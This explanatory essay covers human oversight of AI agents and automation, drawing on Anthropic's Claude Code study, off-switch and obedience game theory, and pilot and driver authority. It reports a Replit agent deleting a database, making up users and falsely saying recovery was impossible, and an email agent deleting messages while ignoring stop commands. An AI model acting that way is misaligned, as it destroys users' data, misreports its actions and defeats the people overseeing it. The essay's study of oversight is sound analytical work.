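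The rise in interruptions may overstate how closely experienced users supervise the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even these users let more than 90% of turns run uninterrupted. New users can refuse an action at the prompt, and if refusals don't count as interruptions, part of the rise may come from experienced users interrupting over actions that new users would have refused. Some interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In 17% of cases, the agent was slow, had got stuck or was doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to carry on alone.

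Anthropic itself offers other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder jobs, which need more human input. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a setting they had never wanted. The study's most experienced users were also unusually active. It counted only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February had averaged about five a day, a rate the hairdresser may never reach with her agent.

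Neither percentage includes the mistakes that nobody stopped, which distinguish good supervision from neglect. The number of interventions is a poor substitute, because a good supervisor has less to do when the agent makes fewer mistakes. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The February study therefore shows that people change how they supervise, but not that they get better at it.

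Short turns are easier to watch, and half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. But the longest turns (the top one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Bainbridge thought people could watch a quiet display for only half an hour. People also seemed less involved in harder work among Anthropic's business customers. A model's labels suggested human involvement in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, and Anthropic thinks the labels overstate human involvement.

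A user who has turned on automatic approval also gets less protection than level 6 would give her, because the agent doesn't wait for a veto. By the time she sees a bad action, it has usually happened, and she can only stop the next one. This is acceptable when she can undo the damage. Only 0.8% of the actions in the business data appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But the hairdresser's cancellation email would also be irreversible, and a single mistake of that kind could matter more than many she can undo.

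The agent can also stop without being interrupted. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. Users can often judge such a choice better than they can judge a command, but they see it only if the agent detects that there is a choice to make.

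Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The test with planted commands supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that watching works better, because nobody planted the same commands for people who were managing by exception.

The user's objection has to reach the machine, whichever arrangement she uses. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, a student essay (Huang, 2026), describes a researcher at Meta who gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email. She told it to suggest what it would archive or delete, and to take no action until she said so. This was management by consent, but only the agent was enforcing it, and when its memory system lost the instruction, it began deleting messages in bulk. She sent it stop commands from her phone,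 but it carried on until she shut down the process by hand.

### The task, the command and the damage

Huang thinks approval often fails because it doesn't cover the outcome. A user authorises a task in ordinary language, such as "build me a booking page". The permission prompts cover single operations, such as running a command or changing a file. Any harm appears in the outcome, which may depend on many operations together. A user can therefore approve the task and every operation and still get an outcome she never agreed to.

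In a well-known example from 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a database. Huang, who relies on a report in Fortune, says that the investor Jason Lemkin was using the agent to build a software prototype on top of a database of business contacts. He set limits and wrote the most important ones in capital letters. The agent worked well enough for eight days. On the ninth, it deleted the records of 1,206 executives and, in Huang's account, made up 4,000 users to cover the damage. When Lemkin asked whether he could get the data back, the agent falsely told him that he couldn't.

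The hairdresser could have a similar accident that is harder to notice. Suppose she asks her agent to remove duplicate entries from her customer list. It requests permission to read the list, create a script, run the script and delete a temporary file, and she approves all four. The script treats any two entries with the same phone number as one person and keeps only the newer note. A mother and her teenage daughter share a number, so the script deletes the daughter's older note, which recorded that she reacts badly to hair dye.

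| | Replit's agent | The hairdresser's agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task the user authorised | Build a prototype on a contacts database | Remove duplicate customers |
| Operations | Separate commands, at least one of which deleted records | Read the list, create a script, run it, delete a temporary file |
| Outcome | 1,206 executives' records deleted | A warning about an allergic reaction lost |

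Huang's explanation fits the hairdresser's case better than it fits Lemkin's. None of her four prompts looked dangerous, and she couldn't have found the problem without reading the script or knowing how it matched customers. Lemkin's records, though, presumably disappeared in one command or a few. A prompt at the right moment could have saved them if it had included a warning that the next step would delete 1,206 real people's records. If it had shown only the command's text, he might have approved it, as most of Anthropic's testers did.

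So a prompt about a single operation can work if it describes the consequence. This is easier for a deletion than for the customer list. A computer can count the rows a command will delete, but nothing in the list shows that two people share a phone. Before running the script, though, the agent could show her the pairs of entries it plans to merge, and she'd recognise the mother and daughter at once.

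Lemkin still had the right to order the agent to restore the data, but he had no reason to do so if he believed the false answer that recovery was impossible. An approver who gets all her information from the agent is in the same position, since she can refuse only what it tells her about. Passi and Singh (2026) add in *The Oversight Fallacy* that agents work fast and across many systems, so a small mistake can spread through a whole process. A person who waits for the agent's report may by then have many errors to fix.

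### Making people explain their approval

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes several ways designers could make people think before they approve an agent's actions. One is to stop at high-stakes moments and ask the approver, for example, what assumption her approval rests on or what evidence would change her mind. Another is to have her record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation. This should make her less likely to start from the agent's answer, and it leaves a record that others can check.

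The question about assumptions might have helped the pilots in Layton and colleagues' study who accepted the computer's route between two storms. A pilot who had to write "this assumes the storms stay where they are" might well have looked at the route again.

Having to give a reason for each approval would do less for someone who doesn't understand the choice. If the hairdresser had to say why she approved a database, her honest answer would be "I assume you know what you're doing". Anyone who read the log would at least see that her approval was not an independent check. She could give a useful reason for allowing the merge of two customers' records, because she knows the customers.

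The main drawback is the time people spend answering. Mitchell and colleagues don't estimate it, but a rough calculation shows why they limit the questions to important moments. Anthropic says that prompts can require dozens or hundreds of decisions from a developer each day. At 30 seconds an answer, 200 decisions would take an hour and 40 minutes, while five would take two and a half minutes. Most people would soon tire of answering 200 questions and paste in the same sentence each time. But if there are only five questions, a person or the agent has to pick the right five decisions to ask about.

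Users may dislike even a few such measures. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people prefer systems that don't try to make them less reliant. The Polish science site Kopalnia Wiedzy calls the proposal very inconvenient, and lists pauses, delays, training and practice without AI among its drawbacks. Recording an independent view first could also double users' work, as happened to the operators in Bainbridge's example who did worse with a computer aid.

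Mitchell and colleagues argue for their proposals but don't report a trial of them. They claim, in part, that overseeing AI gradually wears down the skills needed to oversee it. The evidence from doctors is too mixed to establish this, but the case for making approvers think doesn't depend on it. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands in a single session, before any skill had time to fade.

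Their most easily tested idea is to plant known errors in the agent's output and count how many the person catches. If she misses them, her employer can give her a break, move her to other work or retrain her. Anthropic's experiment used much the same method. In ordinary work, though, the method is a form of surveillance, and a manager could use the scores to punish people. People may also learn to spot the planted errors without getting better at finding real ones.

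Mitchell and colleagues also warn that careless approval could make agents worse. Developers often train models on people's reactions to their output. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, and developers treat each approval as a sign of success, training could produce more such summaries and fewer that prompt a user to look closely. The risk is plausible, but they don't show that it has happened.

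### Who takes the blame

Billings argued that a pilot should have command because she is responsible for the flight. An approval button can reverse this relationship by making a person responsible for actions she doesn't really control. Elish described this position in 2019 as a moral crumple zone. The Straits Times quotes her as saying that a person can end up in it "accidentally or intentionally". A company might add an approval step because it expects people to catch errors, or because it wants a record of who approved the action.

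If the girl with the allergy comes in and the dye burns her scalp, the log will record that the hairdresser approved all four operations. The girl's mother will hold the hairdresser responsible, which is partly fair. She runs the salon, she chose to use the agent, and she could have asked the girl about reactions before mixing the dye. But the prompts didn't show her that the agent was merging two people's records. The developer who designed the prompts could have shown her the pairs of records, and wouldn't learn to do so if the hairdresser were simply told she should have been more careful.

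Holding approvers responsible for mistakes can help if they have the knowledge and time to check the work. According to The Straits Times, Amazon has said that a more senior engineer must sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. A senior engineer can read the code, and may read it more carefully if she is responsible for it. But if agents triple the amount of code and her hours stay the same, she'll have to delay the work or read less of it, however responsible she is.

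Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out oversight duties for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including some used to screen job applicants. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, people must be able to monitor the system for anomalies, intervene, and interpret, override, reverse or disregard its outputs. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

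These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The earlier date covers uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and the later one covers AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. An agent that builds a booking page for a salon almost certainly falls outside both groups.

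Article 14 requires more than an approval button, because it also covers whether the person can understand and reverse what the system does. The duty about automation bias is harder to meet. People tend to trust machines even after being warned not to, so training may change little. Huang also objects that Article 14 doesn't specify whether oversight should apply to tasks, operations or outcomes. A company could have someone approve every operation and argue that this was enough.

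A regulator could use planted errors to check that argument. Suppose a recruiter reviews the candidates that an AI system has rejected, and her employer adds 20 qualified people to the pile. If she confirms 19 of those rejections, her oversight isn't effective, even though she has the power to overrule every one.

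## When should the tool act, ask or leave the choice alone?

If a person can carefully answer only a few questions a day, her agent needs a way to choose which ones to ask. Otherwise, it can act without asking, or do nothing and leave the decision to her.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that worked alongside Microsoft's email and calendar software and chose among these three options. LookOut learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. When the user opened a message, it estimated the probability that she would want to look at her calendar or schedule an appointment. Based on that estimate, it filled in an appointment for her to check, asked whether she wanted one, or did nothing. If it couldn't find a specific date, it opened the calendar at the most likely day, week or month. Horvitz thought it better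 for a program to do less and get it right than to make a precise guess that the user has to undo.

The choice depends on how likely the user is to want the action, and on how good or bad each option would be in either case. Suppose a customer emails the hairdresser to ask for an appointment on Friday. The agent can book it, ask the hairdresser, or leave the email in her inbox. The values here are invented for illustration:

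| Agent's choice | She wants the booking | She doesn't want it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Book it | 1 | 0 |
| Ask her | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |

Asking is slightly worse than booking when she wants the booking, because it interrupts a haircut. Doing nothing is worth only 0.4 in that case, because the customer may go elsewhere before she reads the email.

If p is the probability that she wants the booking, each option has an expected value, which is the average of its two values weighted by how likely they are:

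- Book it: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p
- Ask her: p × 0.85 + (1 − p) × 0.8 = 0.8 + 0.05p
- Do nothing: p × 0.4 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − 0.6p

The agent should do nothing while p is below 0.31, ask once p reaches 0.31, and book without asking once p reaches 0.84. If it couldn't ask, it should book once p reaches 0.625.

These thresholds change with the circumstances. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should be more certain before it acts. If the user is in a hurry, inaction does more harm, so the threshold falls.

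Higher stakes also raise the threshold for acting. Suppose the agent can fit the new customer in only by moving a regular customer's appointment, and doing this against the hairdresser's wishes is worth −4. The agent should now act only if p is at least 0.97. It should still start asking at 0.31, because the values of asking and doing nothing haven't changed.

The timing of a question matters too. Horvitz found that people spent longer on long messages before they wanted help with scheduling, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with those messages. The hairdresser's agent can usually wait until she has finished with a client, but there may be no time for an answer during an aircraft's takeoff, a case Inagaki has analysed mathematically.

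### A question that tells the agent nothing

The value of 0.8 for asking about an unwanted booking assumes that the hairdresser will refuse it. Suppose instead that she accepts 93% of requests, as Claude Code's users did, and does so whether or not she wants the action. (The second part is an extra assumption.)

The user approves the action 93% of the time, whether or not she wants it. A refusal leaves her as if the agent had done nothing. If she wants the action, approving it is worth 0.85 and refusing it 0.4, so asking is worth 0.93 × 0.85 + 0.07 × 0.4, or about 0.82. If she doesn't want it, approving it is worth −4 and refusing it 0.8, so asking is worth 0.93 × (−4) + 0.07 × 0.8, or about −3.66.

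Asking is now never the best option. The agent should do nothing when p is below 0.89 and act without asking when p is above it. Asking comes closest to the other two options at 0.89, where it is worth 0.34 and acting and doing nothing are each worth 0.46.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explains in general terms why asking a person protects her only if her answer carries information about whether the action is good for her. If it carries none, asking amounts to choosing at random between acting and not acting, which can't be better on average than the better of the two. The agent could do equally well without interrupting her by tossing a coin weighted to land on "yes" 93% of the time.

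But asking can be worthwhile even if she isn't very careful. Suppose she approves every action she wants and also some she doesn't. With these values, asking is still the best option over some range of p as long as she approves fewer than about 74% of the unwanted actions. Anthropic's testers let through 86% of the dangerous commands. Perhaps a prompt that described the consequences would have brought them below 74%, and the change in wording would then have made asking worthwhile.

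### Why an unsure machine should let her decide

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied whether a machine would let a person switch it off. In their game, a robot acts for a person's benefit but isn't certain what is good for her. It can act immediately and bypass her off switch, tell her its plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, she can let it go ahead or switch it off. The payoff is 0 if the robot is switched off.

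Suppose the plan is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. If the robot acts immediately, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits and she always judges correctly, she allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Deferring to her therefore raises the expected value by 4.

Suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e, which simplifies to 6 − 10e. This is more than 2 when e is below 0.4. The robot would be wrong 40% of the time if it always acted, so in this example it should defer to anyone who is wrong less often.

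The more certain a robot is that its plan is good, the more accurate the user must be for deferring to her to be worthwhile. If the plan is good with probability 0.9, acting immediately is worth 8 and deferring is worth 9 − 10e, where e is the user's error rate, so deferring is better only if she is wrong less than 10% of the time. As an extreme case, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car should be fairly sure that its job is to drive there safely, and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so nobody should give the toddler an off switch.

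They also derive a general formula for a robot whose estimate of the plan's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from deferring = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here c is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess, and s is the average rate at which her chance of approving a plan rises with the plan's value. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and her answers depend strongly on the plan's value. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. If she approves 93% of plans whatever their value, s is zero and deferring can't produce a gain.

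*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a follow-up, reaches a similar result in a game where the person first tells the robot something about her preferences. If she is fully rational, the robot never disables its off switch. If she isn't, the robot keeps deferring to her only if it is uncertain about her preferences, and even then it may not.

In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, so designers shouldn't simply make machines as unsure as possible. Extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. This loss could be serious for a coding agent, which chooses among many actions.

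Their model also assumes that the robot can learn about the person's aims only from her decision. They acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source and then decide for itself. An agent that can search the hairdresser's old emails for her preferences has less reason to wait for her decision, though she may welcome this if it finds the right answer.

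### Disobeying an order

In the off-switch game, the machine proposes and the person responds. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) reverses these roles, so the person gives an order and the machine chooses whether to follow it. The person knows what she wants but sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve it.

One theoretical model compares two machines that take orders from a user. The first does whatever she orders. The second treats her orders as evidence of what she wants, then takes the action that seems best for her. If its model of her is correct, the second machine provably does at least as well as the first on average. The best possible machine would obey every order only if she never gave a wrong one. The more often she errs, the more the machine can eventually gain by using its own judgment, but the more slowly it learns, because her orders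 are worse evidence of what she wants.

This is a mathematical version of the argument for letting the better judge decide. It would justify an agent in ignoring the hairdresser's order to store her bookings in a spreadsheet, if the agent is right about what she wants from her booking page.

Milli and colleagues then give the machine an incorrect model. They simulate a person who cares about ten features of each action, and vary how many features the machine takes into account. A machine that is missing some of the features obeys less than it should, and can do worse than one that follows every order. A machine with extra, irrelevant features obeys more than it needs to, but still does better than one that follows every order. Milli and colleagues recommend giving the machine too many features rather than too few.

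Suppose the hairdresser wants the spreadsheet because her accountant imports it every month. An agent that evaluates her order only on cost, speed and double bookings will probably treat it as a mistake. More evidence about those factors won't help, because they don't include her reason for the order.

Milli and colleagues propose a test for this. The machine follows the first ten orders unconditionally and checks whether each would be the best choice under some set of preferences it can represent. If too many orders fail, the machine treats its model as probably incomplete and keeps obeying. In the simulations, this improved the results when the model was missing features and did no harm when it wasn't. An agent that can't make sense of several of the hairdresser's orders should likewise suspect that it has misunderstood her. A language model doesn't have a neat list of ten features, though,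 so its designers would need another way to run the test.

Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience. Their theorem favours disobedience only if the machine has a correct model of the person, which they think it almost certainly won't.

### An agent designed for the cases it will get

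When an agent acts without anyone reviewing its choices, the person has to decide in advance which kinds of case to hand over. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) ask how to design such an agent when it and the person each have information the other lacks.

Suppose the hairdresser's agent sets the length of each appointment from the customer's past visits, which don't show who is about to get married. The hairdresser knows who the brides are and books them all herself, because they need three hours. An agent designed to be as accurate as possible for all customers would make some ordinary appointments too long, in case the customer was a bride. A better design would leave brides out of the calculation, since the agent never books them.

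Greenwood and colleagues work through a numerical example with 16 equally likely situations. The person can sort them into four kinds and the machine into four different kinds. The right action in each situation is a number between 0 and 40, and the penalty is the square of the error. In one of the person's four kinds, the right action is always 40, so she makes no mistakes there.

Their figures imply an average penalty of 204 if she decides everything and 202 if the best standalone machine does. If she hands over only the three kinds of case that this machine handles better than she does, the penalty falls to 54.5. Greenwood and colleagues then design a second machine for just those three kinds. Its average penalty would be about 268 alone but is 5.3 with her, so choosing between the machines by testing them without her would lead to the wrong choice.

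Greenwood and colleagues prove that finding the best design is NP-hard, which means that no known efficient method solves every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A company could instead release a general agent, see when people use it, redesign it for those uses and repeat. This process eventually settles on a design, though not always the best one. In simulations of fairly simple tasks, the result was close to the best when the person and the machine each had many features to base decisions on.

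A company that wants people to use its agent as much as possible may make a worse agent. In the model, a person hands over a type of case whenever the machine is even slightly better at it than she is. The company could therefore make an agent that is barely better than she is at everything, even though she would do better with one that was excellent at half the work and left the rest to her. Greenwood and colleagues show that the difference between the two designs can be arbitrarily large.

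The model assumes that the person knows which kinds of cases the machine handles better. The hairdresser can learn this more easily about appointment lengths than about databases, because she will run late if the agent gets the lengths wrong.

### Learning together when to ask

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an agent and a human who each decide how much attention a decision deserves. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask. At the same time, the human chooses whether to trust the agent or check its work, without knowing what the agent has chosen. The human can change or stop the action only if the agent asks and the human checks. Overman and Bayati rule out intervention when the agent acts without asking, to represent work in which forcing an agent to stop would be impractical or too costly.

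Under two conditions, an agent that gains by acting instead of asking at a given step provably does not make the human worse off. Their interests must be linked so that one shared quantity reflects whatever either of them gains by changing its own behaviour. The human must also get no separate benefit from being asked more often.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the human the same reward. But then the guarantee follows almost immediately, because anything that benefits the agent benefits the human by definition. Overman and Bayati present the conditions as specifications for a designer to meet, and prove weaker guarantees for rewards that differ slightly. The hairdresser can't tell from these results whether her own agent meets the conditions.

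The shared reward in their experiments includes a large penalty for an unsafe action and small penalties for asking and checking. In a simple grid world with lava in the agent's path, the penalty is 50 for stepping into the lava and 0.1 each for asking and checking. Asking and checking together carry a penalty of 0.2, so if the check always works, they are worthwhile whenever the chance of stepping into lava at that moment is above 0.4%. The agent and the simulated human learned to avoid the lava completely, and by the end each intervened on about 28% of steps.

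A second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant receives incomplete instructions. In one, a user asks the assistant to give guests access to a smart lock, and it has to determine who is on the guest list and how long their access should last. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and only 3.9% of the safe ones, which would be excellent for a coding agent.

But the "human" was another language model, trained alongside the agent on the same reward, and it checked 99.8% of the risky steps. It had no other work to distract it and had learned the consequences of a missed check through repeated practice. The scenarios also guaranteed that a step was safe if the agent asked and the "human" checked. The experiment therefore shows that two models can learn when to ask and check, but not whether checks by a tired person would protect anyone. Overman and Bayati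 say that tests with real people have yet to be done.

### What the calculations leave out

Someone has to supply the numbers. LookOut came with default values, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. Most people would probably leave the defaults alone, so the designers would in effect decide how often the program asked. The hairdresser would also struggle to say whether moving a regular customer's appointment is worth −4 or −1. At −1, the agent should act from p = 0.92, compared with 0.97 at −4. When p is just above the threshold, the agent would be wrong about 8% of the time at −1 and about 3% of the time at −4.

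The agent also has to estimate p, and it may misjudge its uncertainty. Suppose it is 98% sure of each booking in a group, but the hairdresser wants only 90% of them. If an unwanted booking is worth −4, the agent will act on all of them, for an average value of 0.5. Asking would have been worth about 0.85 if she had answered carefully. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct, and here the agent wouldn't ask the questions that could reveal its mistake. It could check itself by occasionally asking about bookings it feels sure of, though this would cause a few unnecessary interruptions.

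People may also value making a decision themselves, whatever the result. Suppose the agent is choosing a photograph for the top of the booking page, and the hairdresser would enjoy picking it. If that enjoyment adds 0.1 to the value of asking in the original example, the agent should act alone only when p is at least 0.95, up from 0.84. Greenwood and colleagues acknowledge that people like to keep control of decisions and suggest ways to add this to their model, but warn that their results might not hold with that change. Overman and Bayati's second condition excludes a person who simply enjoys being asked.

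None of these models accounts for the person's skill fading. Suppose the hairdresser judges plans wrongly 20% of the time. In the example where a plan is good with probability 0.6, deferring to her is worth 4 and acting without her is worth 2, so the agent should defer. If she then spends a year on other work and her error rate rises to 45%, the value of deferring falls to 1.5, below that of acting without her, so the agent should stop asking her. She would then get even less practice. The evidence that skills fade in this way is mixed, but if they do, an agent that considers each decision separately would have no reason to prevent it.

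## When should the machine be able to overrule the person?

US aviation law puts the person in charge. Under *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, a section of the federal regulations published online in the eCFR, the pilot "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may depart from the other flying rules. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, compares this authority to that of a ship's captain in the days of sail and adds that the pilot can't pass the blame to anyone else.

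Billings based his case for human command on this responsibility and also on events that designers didn't foresee. The second argument is stronger than it may look, because a machine that overrules a pilot is applying a rule that engineers wrote years earlier, and they couldn't see the ice on her wings or smell the smoke in her cockpit.

The law is mostly about which person is in charge, so it doesn't settle what the machine may do. For example, an airline rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) gives the pilot in command full authority over the other crew members. It doesn't say that the controls must carry out everything the pilot orders, and regulators have certified airliners whose computers block some commands.

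### One or two seconds on the runway

Inagaki calls the principle of human command reasonable but doubts that it should always hold. People get tired, misread situations and miss warnings. A button that calls for the machine's help may not solve this, because people who most need help have little attention to spare for pressing it.

Experiments in which people juggle several tasks give some support for letting the computer decide when to switch on automation. In one, people did slightly worse when the computer switched it on without asking them. But in another, the computer's timing seemed to work better than people's own when the workload could jump suddenly. Tired people were also less likely to switch on the automation when they were supposed to.

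In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) also challenge the argument from responsibility. They think it may be unwise to blame an operator who had almost no time to prevent an accident just because she held all the authority. This is a fair reply to Billings, but it is incomplete. If the machine steps in and causes an accident, someone other than the operator has to answer for it, presumably the company that designed the machine.

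Inagaki's best-developed example is an airliner accelerating down the runway when a warning indicates that an engine has failed. Below a certain speed, called V1, the pilot should abort the take-off. At or above V1, she should continue, because there may not be enough runway left to stop. She has one or two seconds to notice the warning, interpret it, decide, and start closing the throttles.

Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, compares the losses to expect if the pilot makes this decision and if an automatic system does. The model has four ingredients:

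- The warning may be true or false.
- The pilot may judge it true, judge it false, or hesitate.
- A pilot who hesitates follows one of two policies. A trustful pilot assumes that the engine has failed, and a distrustful one assumes that it is working.
- A wrong or late decision has a cost. The aircraft may take off when it should have stopped, and then have to dump fuel and make an emergency landing. It may stop for no reason. Or it may try to stop too late and run off the end of the runway.

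In the table, L is the expected loss once the warning has sounded, for the automatic system (AS), a trustful pilot (TP) and a distrustful pilot (DP).

| When the warning sounds | Expected losses | Who should decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Far below V1 | L(DP) ≤ L(TP) ≤ L(AS) | The pilot |
| Near V1, where a pilot who doesn't hesitate can still abort in time | L(DP) ≤ L(TP), no fixed place for L(AS) | It depends |
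| Almost at V1, where only the automatic system can abort in time | L(DP) ≤ L(TP), no fixed place for L(AS) | It depends |
| So close to V1 that neither can | L(AS) ≤ L(DP) ≤ L(TP) | The automatic system |

The top and bottom rows are intuitive. In the top row, far below V1, the pilot has time to recognise a false warning, whereas a system that relies on its sensor will stop the aircraft unnecessarily. In the bottom row, the aircraft should take off whether or not the engine has failed, so the automatic system needs only the speed, while a startled pilot may still try to stop. The case for machine authority is strongest here partly because the system does not have to diagnose the engine correctly.

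A better display could make the same difference. "Engine failure" means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to work out which action to take under pressure. If the display shows "Go" or "Abort" instead, the three losses in the bottom row become equal, and the pilot can keep the decision. But when Inagaki and two colleagues tested such a display in a flight simulator, some aircraft still ran off the runway if people had full authority, while none did if the computer could take over and continue the take-off.

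A sudden takeover can confuse a pilot. Inagaki and colleagues therefore added a level 6.5 to the ten-level scale, at which the machine announces an action and then takes it at once. The pilot has no time to veto the action, as she would at level 6, but she knows why the aircraft is moving.

### Braking for a driver who hasn't reacted

Drivers have even less time than pilots, and much less training. Yet the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires every driver to have her vehicle under control in all circumstances. Inagaki and Sheridan argue that cars should sometimes take authority from the driver without the driver's consent, which they call machine-initiated trading of authority.

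Suppose the car in front brakes hard and the driver doesn't react. Her car can warn her, or it can brake. A warning prevents the accident only if three things happen:

chance that a warning works = P(car detects the danger) × P(car detects that she isn't braking) × P(she brakes in time after the warning)

Automatic braking removes the last factor, the chance that the driver responds to the warning. With invented values of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.7 for the three factors, a warning prevents 68% of these accidents and automatic braking prevents 97%. Even if every driver responded, a warning would only equal automatic braking on this measure.

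When the car wrongly detects a danger, a warning is annoying, but an emergency stop may cause the car behind to hit the driver's car. Inagaki and Sheridan discuss this risk but don't account for how rare real emergencies are, which greatly affects the share of stops that are unnecessary. Suppose one traffic situation in 10,000 is dangerous, and the sensors report a danger in one of every 1,000 safe ones. If the driver isn't braking, the car will make about ten unnecessary emergency stops for each necessary one.

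The car can reduce these errors by waiting while its sensors collect more data. Waiting makes a warning less useful, since the driver needs time to respond, but a computer can brake almost immediately. Emergency braking systems may therefore wait until less than a second before a collision. This also gives the driver a chance to brake first, so the car takes over only if the driver hasn't braked by then.

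Inagaki compared three designs in computer simulations of inattentive drivers. The first only warned the driver, the second braked if the driver didn't respond to the warning, and the third warned and braked at the same moment (level 6.5). The warning-only design led to significantly more accidents than either of the others.

Crash records also suggest that these systems prevent collisions. In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, compared cars with and without them. Cars that only warned the driver ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often, and cars that also braked did so 50% less often. In 2025, a partnership of carmakers and the US road safety regulator estimated the reduction at 46% for cars from model years 2015–2017 and 52% for those from 2021–2023. Drivers were not assigned the systems at random, so some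 of the difference may arise because careful drivers are more likely to buy them. These figures are still much better evidence than a simulation, because they include the effects of faults in real sensors.

Japanese regulators worried that drivers would stop watching the road if the car dealt with every emergency. Designers therefore limited early systems to reducing the damage from a collision, as Inagaki (2011) explains in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*. Inagaki thinks the worry is weaker for emergency braking than for cruise control, because cruise control lets a driver relax for an hour, while relying on emergency braking gains her a few seconds and risks her life.

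In machine-initiated trading, the machine can also hand control back to the person. Suppose a car with automatic lane-keeping detects that the driver has barely touched the wheel for some time and hands the steering back to wake her up. If it does this silently, she may watch the car drift towards the edge of the lane and expect it to correct itself. An announcement a few seconds earlier would help, but a drowsy driver might miss that too. Taking over the brakes for a moment seems safer than giving the wheel to someone who may be asleep.

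### Hard and soft limits

Drivers seem to mind more when a car stops them from doing something than when it acts for them. In simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan describe, drivers readily accepted automatic braking after they had failed to brake. They were less willing to accept a car that blocked a lane change when a faster vehicle was approaching from behind, although blocking the change prevented more accidents than a warning did. The researchers suggest that people accept help with something they failed to do but resent being forbidden to do what they want. The computer in these experiments never made a mistake, so drivers of real cars might have more reason to object.

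Inagaki and Sheridan distinguish a hard limit, which the driver can't override, from a soft one, which she can. With a soft limit, the steering wheel becomes stiffer when she starts a lane change that the computer judges dangerous, but she can still complete it by pushing harder. A hard limit stops more accidents, but a soft limit lets her override the computer when it is wrong about an approaching vehicle.

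Airliners have both hard limits and limits the pilot can override. While the flight computers are working normally, they keep an Airbus A320 from banking beyond 67 degrees or raising its nose so far that the wings stall, however far the pilot moves the stick. On a Boeing 777, the control wheel pushes back once the aircraft banks beyond about 35 degrees, but the pilot can bank further by pushing harder.

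A hard limit, which the pilot can't override, is useful when she has to react instantly. If a mountain appears ahead, she can pull the stick all the way back and let the computers find the steepest safe climb. With a soft limit, which she can override, she has to judge for herself how far to go. The argument for soft limits is that she may have a good reason to exceed the normal range and no time to explain it to a computer.

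A 1985 incident supports arguments both for and against hard limits on what a pilot can do. A Boeing 747 near San Francisco lost power in one engine, rolled over after the captain disconnected the autopilot, and dived 32,000 feet before he recovered. The recovery subjected the aircraft to about five times the force of gravity, damaging it, but it landed. A hard limit of 2.5 times gravity, like the one on the Airbus, might have prevented him from pulling out so sharply, but a hard limit on banking might have stopped the roll that started the dive.

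### Steering together

The stiff steering wheel also suggests that person and machine can share control, working on the same task at the same time instead of taking turns. In one form of shared control, a motor gently pushes the steering wheel towards the path the computer has calculated, and the driver can go along with the push or resist it.

Three researchers debated these options in front of their students for ten years before publishing *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022). Abbink wants drivers to share control for as long as they are responsible for taking over. A driver who can feel the computer steering stays alert and notices its mistakes. In one simulator study, the sensors failed without warning just before a bend. Drivers who were sharing control stayed in their lane, while everyone who had left the steering to the automation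 went off the road.

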